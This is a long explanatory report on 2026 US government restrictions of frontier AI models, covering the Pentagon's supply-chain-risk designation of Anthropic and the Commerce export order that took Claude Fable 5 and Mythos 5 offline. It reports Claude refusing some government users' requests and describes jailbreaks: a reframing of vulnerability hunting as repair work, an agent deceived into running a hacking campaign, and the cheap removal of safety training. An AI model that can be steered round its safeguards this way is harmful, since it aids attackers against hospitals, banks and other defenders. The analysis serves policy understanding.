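# Government restrictions on access to frontier AI models on security grounds, and the missing review procedure

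## How a government can restrict an AI model, and what a review procedure contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and until recently they decided for themselves who could use them. In 2026 the US government began taking part in those decisions on national security grounds. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. In June an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6. The government has published no general procedure for such decisions, and much of the dispute since then has been about the lack of one.

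### How people reach a model

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that training adjusts and that help determine the model's output. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. A government that wants to restrict a model therefore needs to know who has the file and who controls users' access to it.

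With a chat service such as Claude.ai, the developer keeps the weights on computers that it owns or rents. The user opens an account, types a request and gets text back. The developer can close an account or turn off the whole model within minutes, but it usually doesn't know the user's nationality. When the June order barred foreign nationals from the two Claude models, Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut out everybody.

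A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The developer can still cut off access, but it sees only the paying company, not the individual user. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a business's requests may come from internal tools, sales platforms or autonomous agents, some of which adopt the newest model automatically. The customer, which knows its own staff, therefore has to help apply any rule about who may use a model, and has to trace every tool that calls the model.

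Cloud companies also resell access to AI models, so a government can address an order to the reseller as well as to the developer. A withdrawal or return is complete only once the reseller acts. Amazon's cloud business offered Fable 5 through its Amazon Bedrock service and through a version of Anthropic's own platform (AWS, 2026), and Google and Microsoft sold access too. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it gave a date for its own services but promised the cloud versions only "as quickly as possible".

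Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and there is no account to close. The model's safeguards are also fairly easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on this, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through the developer's own customization service, but removal is far cheaper with public weights, and nobody can reverse it.

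A government's best chance to restrict an open-weight model is therefore before it is published. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, compares the problem with the US attempt in the 1990s to treat strong encryption as a munition. The code spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the US government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. As a result, the US government can most easily switch off American companies' closed AI models, but it can do very little about a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

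### Why access became a security question

Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, and a model that reads code well can find them. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), banks and hospitals can use this skill to detect and patch holes in their systems, while attackers can use it to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals. Defenders and attackers do much the same work until they find a flaw, and it is often impossible to tell from the text of a request which of them sent it.

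This worry was theoretical for years, but there is now evidence for it, much of which Woodward and Rogoyski assemble. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against roughly thirty organizations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told a Claude coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that over eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. By July, in a British and American government test of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, the strongest closed models finished the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.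 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in one out of ten.

Those July figures for closed models come from tests with the safeguards switched off, so they measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Real attacks so far have also mostly relied on familiar failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Defenders have benefited too. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about, in time for a patch. It is hard to tell from this record whether attackers or defenders gain more. Woodward and Rogoyski think well-resourced defenders may gain an advantage while poorer organizations, and countries without access, fall behind. If they are right, restricting access also weakens some defenders' security.

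In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, while Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Much of the public version's protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. The arrangement depends on those safeguards working, so a report that someone has bypassed them can become a matter for the government.

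A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be instructed not to reveal the endings of novels. A customer pastes in an invented last page of one mystery and asks for corrections, and the chatbot corrects the murderer's name. This is a narrow jailbreak because it works for one book, using one trick. A universal jailbreak would be wording that made the chatbot reveal the ending of any book in the shop.

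The difference matters because narrow jailbreaks are common. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in use in the industry is vulnerable to them, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. Anthropic had an interest in saying so that month, but the claim is consistent with research on how shallow safety training is. Anthropic also distinguishes a minor kind of jailbreak that only unlocks requests that the classifiers block as a precaution and that are very unlikely to do harm. The industry has a common severity score for ordinary software flaws, but as of June 2026 it had none for jailbreaks, and governments had no agreed threshold for acting on a jailbreak.

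### Four legal and practical routes

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. The restrictions depend on who receives the item and where.

Under a procurement ban, an agency stops buying a product or forbids its contractors to use it on government work, but other customers can still use it. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was a procurement ban.

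Officials can make an informal request, which the company agrees to knowing what other powers they hold. Because there is no order, a court has nothing to review. The Brennan Center says that under the voluntary testing scheme in President Trump's executive order of June 2026, a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but would know that it might face legal and financial retaliation.

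Product or market rules, such as those for cars and medicines, set conditions that every seller must meet, whoever the buyer is.

### The vocabulary of export control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US export control system for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The National Law Review explains that an export subject to a license requirement cannot go ahead without a license, which is an official authorization from BIS.

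Suppose a company in San Jose, California, holds design documents for a machine tool, and BIS requires a license to send them to Brazil. If the company emails them to a customer in São Paulo, that is an export. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, it is also an export if the company hands them to a Brazilian engineer it employs in San Jose on a work visa. This is usually called a deemed export, and BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that the law treats the release as an export to the person's country of nationality. The rule does not apply if the engineer is a US citizen or permanent resident, or has protected status as a refugee. If she has since become a citizen of Portugal, the release counts as an export to Portugal, because the most recent citizenship or permanent residency governs, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes.

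The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It does not cover object code, the form that machines run. It is legally disputed whether the rule applies when a foreigner types questions into a chatbot.

Normally a company can check the published regulations to see whether its product needs a license. BIS can also privately send one company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license for stated transactions. If BIS had never controlled the machine tool documents, the San Jose company could share them with its engineer until the letter came, and after that it would need a license. A rival with the same tool and no letter could keep sharing its documents without a license. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily (2023) complained of this unequal treatment.

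In the letter, BIS also states how it will treat applications, anywhere from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, and a recipient that goes ahead without a license breaks the regulations, as the law firm Venable (2024) points out. Section 744.22 of BIS's regulations, one of the clauses that authorize such letters, covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. Under that clause, the bureau can choose whether to notify a company privately or publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

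An ordinary reason to use an is-informed letter is that it takes effect at once, while a public rule takes time to write. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often followed by public rules. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before it announced broad restrictions that October. The June order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter, but it had a far wider reach than the earlier ones.

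### The parts of a review procedure

A review procedure is a set of published rules on how the government reaches a decision to restrict something and how the affected party can contest it. Such procedures differ a good deal between industries, but a reasonably complete one has seven elements:

1. A named decision-maker, so that the company knows which official or office is responsible.
2. A published standard, which the company can read before it releases the product.
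3. Evidence shown to the affected party, in confidence where necessary.
4. Notice and a chance to fix the problem, before the restriction or, in an emergency, soon after it.
5. A deadline for the government to decide.
6. Written reasons, including answers to the company's objections.
7. An appeal to somebody other than the office that made the decision, usually a court.

American car recalls include most of these, and a case from spring 2026 shows them being applied quickly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had learned of twelve crashes in which a replacement air bag inflator burst and threw metal into the car. Ten drivers died. The inflators carried the mark of a Chinese manufacturer, DTN, and had probably entered the country illegally.

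The law gives the decision to the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated the power to NHTSA's head. It also sets the standard, which is a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the government must make an initial decision, send the manufacturer the information behind it and publish a notice. It can make the decision final only after the manufacturer and any other interested person have had a chance to respond.

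NHTSA opened its formal investigation in October 2025 and twice asked DTN for data, but DTN answered only once. The initial decision of April 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026), lists each crash by date and place. Because of the deaths, NHTSA skipped the letter it often sends asking a manufacturer to recall a product voluntarily. It also held no public hearing and allowed only 15 days for written comments.

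DTN used them to argue that nobody could prove that the inflators had caused the deaths, and that the parts might be counterfeits. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators*, dated April 29, answers both objections in writing. It cites autopsy and police reports as evidence of the cause. It also says that DTN had offered no evidence of counterfeiting, and that counterfeiting would not change the decision because a defective inflator is dangerous whoever made it. The ban on sales took effect that day, 27 days after the initial decision.

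A manufacturer that still disagrees can go to a federal district court, where the agency bears the burden of proof, according to NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*. The deadline is the weakest of the seven elements here, because the booklet mentions only that investigations generally end within 12 months. In this case, almost three years passed between the first complaint and the order.

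Cars are also an imperfect model for AI because publishing a working jailbreak lets attackers use it, while publishing an autopsy report does not help anyone make an air bag explode. This is a reason to show some evidence only to the company. Recall law already has a similar arrangement, since NHTSA accepts confidential business information under separate rules.

The full procedure is also rarely used. The April order was NHTSA's first recall order in decades, as the law firm Sidley noted in *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026). Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, before the agency gets involved. The law requires them to report and remedy safety defects, and they can read in advance what will happen if they refuse.

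## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In February and March 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and tried to make military contractors drop the company too. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, relied on two statutes with written procedures. Anthropic sued in San Francisco, where it won, and in Washington, where it lost.

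### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and fire on a target by itself.

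In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

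The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a vendor should not add limits of its own. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and told him that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

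### The agency ban and the designation

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to strong-arm the military into obeying its terms of service.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic from then on. Read literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as writing advertisements.

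Agencies began complying the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons later sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

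In the memo, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and further as it behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of March 4, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

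### What the two statutes require

Hegseth signed two designation letters, one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law firm Jones Walker describes section 3252 as the narrower, military statute, while section 4713 applies across federal procurement. Lin's order sets out the terms of section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out those of section 4713.

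| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate covered information technology |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the class of purchasing actions that the finding allows |
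| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | Notice and a chance to reply beforehand, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the need is urgent |
| What the government can ban | The supplier's products in the Pentagon's national security systems, including through subcontractors | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Court | Federal district court, with a possible bar if the Pentagon limits disclosure | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

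Neither statute covers the boots company's advertising, and government lawyers conceded in San Francisco that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his post. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) notes that using section 3252 against an American company appeared to be unprecedented, and names Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei as earlier targets.

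The Pentagon skipped several of section 3252's steps. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that anyone had considered one. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The Pentagon's own regulations require the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had moved this work to his office. Government lawyers called the errors harmless, but Lin rejected that argument, partly because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

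Section 4713 normally gives the supplier a chance to respond before the agency head decides, but it allows the decision to come first when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Anthropic was notified only after the decision, and its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026), gives March 19 as the date it received the determination itself. The company could still ask the Pentagon to reconsider. It had the Pentagon's answer by June 4, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the exclusion stayed in place.

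### The rulings

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She thought the measures were too broad for the government's stated purpose. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that if the concern was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude."

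She had no authority over the section 4713 designation, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it while the case went on, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. As a result, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

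On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

The judge held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote it for covert acts, such as a supplier inserting malicious code into a system, and openly arguing over contract terms is not a covert act. She also found the designation arbitrary because the government had changed its explanation during the case and had assembled its evidence in a few days to support a decision Hegseth had already announced.

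Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Under that decision, the government must give a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before applying such a label, unless the government shows a specific need for urgency. The Pentagon had shown no such need. Nor did secrecy prevent it from sharing the evidence with Anthropic, since it had later filed its whole record on the public docket.

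Finally, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She rejected the government's request for a seven-day delay but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

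The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national security risk under section 4713. The court also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

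Both judgments can stand because they concern different designations. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in its November 16 update. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Axios expected an appeal against the August judgment as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). As 2026 ends, Anthropic is free of the section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it.

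### A buyer's choice or a punishment

Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Its best argument for doing more than changing suppliers is that defense contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government, so ending Anthropic's own contract would have left the model inside other companies' systems.

An AI model also differs from most equipment in that its maker trains it to refuse some tasks. The D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that Claude's restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A later dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for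 an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, a military planner would understandably object.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

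Lin's order makes these incidents look less alarming. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited to her happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the overseas dispute, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. On military systems, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two remaining restrictions, and the Pentagon tests each model before deploying it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

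The government's conduct also suggests that it did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth had considered compelling the company to supply Claude, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with it after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers defended the designation in May by arguing that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time". At the time, the administration was looking for ways to adopt Mythos.

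The two courts disagree directly on the First Amendment. The Washington majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin treated Amodei's public explanation of the refusal as the protected speech. She noted that Anthropic had worked under the same two restrictions for two years without the Pentagon calling it a security risk, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the press.

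Lin's reading is hard to dismiss because Michael's memo listed the company's public relations among the factors that had raised the risk. The Washington court had an easier question, since it was reviewing only the exclusion from Pentagon systems. Concerns about weapons and warfighting might justify that exclusion, but they do not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency also had to stop using Claude.

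### What the written procedure changed

The two statutes, as written, meet the seven elements of a review procedure fairly well. They name the decision-maker, set a public standard, require written findings, and let the company go to a court that is independent of the Pentagon. They were much less useful in February, when Hegseth announced the decision first and his staff produced the supporting documents over the next two working days.

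Because Anthropic could go to court, the government had to defend its reasons, and it soon dropped one of them. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael omitted the claim and wrote only about the risk in future updates. Lin thought that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had asked before acting.

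Lin issued a first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide, and the section 4713 exclusion was in force throughout. Anthropic had predicted that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but the injunction prevented much of that loss.

Having two statutes also gave the Pentagon a fallback. The section 4713 designation survived the August ruling, so Michael could announce afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported his announcement. Section 4713's definition covers "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

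Other suppliers now have to work out how far this definition extends. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain how it applies to them. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, but its concern is practical. Many software companies restrict how customers may use their products, and they cannot tell from the statute which restrictions the Pentagon might treat as a risk.

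## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 affected all of Anthropic's customers, whereas the Pentagon's designation had affected one group. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license before any foreign national could use either model. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. Lutnick let selected organizations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and dropped the license requirement on June 30. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use.

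### The release and the Amazon report

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos models before anyone reported a jailbreak. In April, Anthropic had offered an earlier version to 12 organizations through Project Glasswing, its program for finding and patching flaws in important software. About 40 more American companies joined in consultation with US security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that when the program expanded abroad, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to the same account.

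Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The company named in press accounts denied any link to China, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications customer when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to impose a measure that some of them already wanted.

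Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that nobody objected. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* rated Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. The filters passed requests that touched protected subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

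Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguards could be bypassed. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) cites the company's report on Fable 5, in which Anthropic wrote that Britain's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Since everyone involved knew that bypasses existed, the June dispute was about how much a bypass exposed.

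Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also resold its models, tested Fable 5 in the week of its release. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and summarized it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it directly to look for security problems, but it complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. Its answers revealed where the flaws were, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

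Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. By Herrera and Nolan's account, the government learned of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday, June 11, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Politico's source, whom Nolan cites, said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

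### Friday, June 12

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before ordering it to do so, but their accounts of the request differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source said that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

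The ninety-minute deadline was thus for an informal demand. It passed at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before any legal order arrived. Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 in ninety minutes but could hardly have fixed it, since the fix that eventually satisfied the government came at the end of the month. Over several calls, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

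The June directive was a letter from Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The requirement applied "until further notice". Lutnick gave no reason for it, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Whether those laws cover access to an AI model is disputed.

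That night, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, complaining that it had received only verbal evidence. The company had worked out for itself which report the government was probably relying on. Users had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals became a ban on everyone

In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. Lutnick's order covered people abroad, foreigners inside the United States and, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer can block most users abroad by their internet addresses, and Anthropic already prohibited use from within China. But internet addresses do not show which users inside the United States are foreigners.

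Suppose a hospital in Ohio has twelve programmers who share one account, and one of them is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Under the deemed export rule, serving her counts as an export to India, so Anthropic may serve only the other eleven, but it cannot see who typed a request. The hospital knows who its programmers are, but may not know that one of its programming tools sends requests to Fable 5. If the Indian programmer uses that tool once, Anthropic has violated an order that carries criminal penalties.

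Checking passports would not have solved the problem either, because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had, by its own count, deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It would also have wrongly excluded permanent residents, whom the usual export rules treat like citizens. Applying for licenses was not a quick solution, since the company could not serve a foreign user until Commerce granted one.

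Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organizations that Anthropic had vetted, but many of those organizations also employ foreigners. When Lutnick later reopened the model to some of the organizations, he exempted their foreign employees as a group, so they didn't have to sort their security teams by nationality.

The officials probably foresaw the shutdown. They had spent the day asking for the models' removal, and the nationality rule achieved it.

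### From the shutdown to the return

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite.

Security specialists doubt that such safeguards are possible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published that same month by Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. By June 18, Politico was reporting a different deal, in which Anthropic and the government would jointly develop a way to judge how dangerous future jailbreaks are. The government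 seems to have moved from demanding an unbreakable model to asking for a better filter and a way to grade jailbreaks.

Lutnick changed the license requirement in two further letters:

| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for any foreign person, anywhere | The same |
| June 26 | No license for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees; still needed for others | No change |
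| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter at length. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the model would reach the wrong people, and that appropriate safeguards were now in place for trusted partners. He listed those partners in an annex. Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (2026) describes them as major US companies and government agencies. The letter did not explain how Anthropic had met the department's concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change", and to change the list of partners at any time.

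He withdrew the requirement for both models four days later, in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. In a public post, reproduced in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required the government to approve AI models, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 three weeks earlier without approval.

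Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 access for a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government about its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Officials evidently kept some say over who could use the model even though partners no longer needed a license.

### What the jailbreak gave away

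The government's fear makes most sense given the abilities that Fable 5's filters block. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. A hole in Fable 5's filters might have exposed those abilities. An administration official told Axios that competing models did not reach Mythos 5's level, and that any that did would have to go through the administration first so the government could make sure its own defenses were ready.

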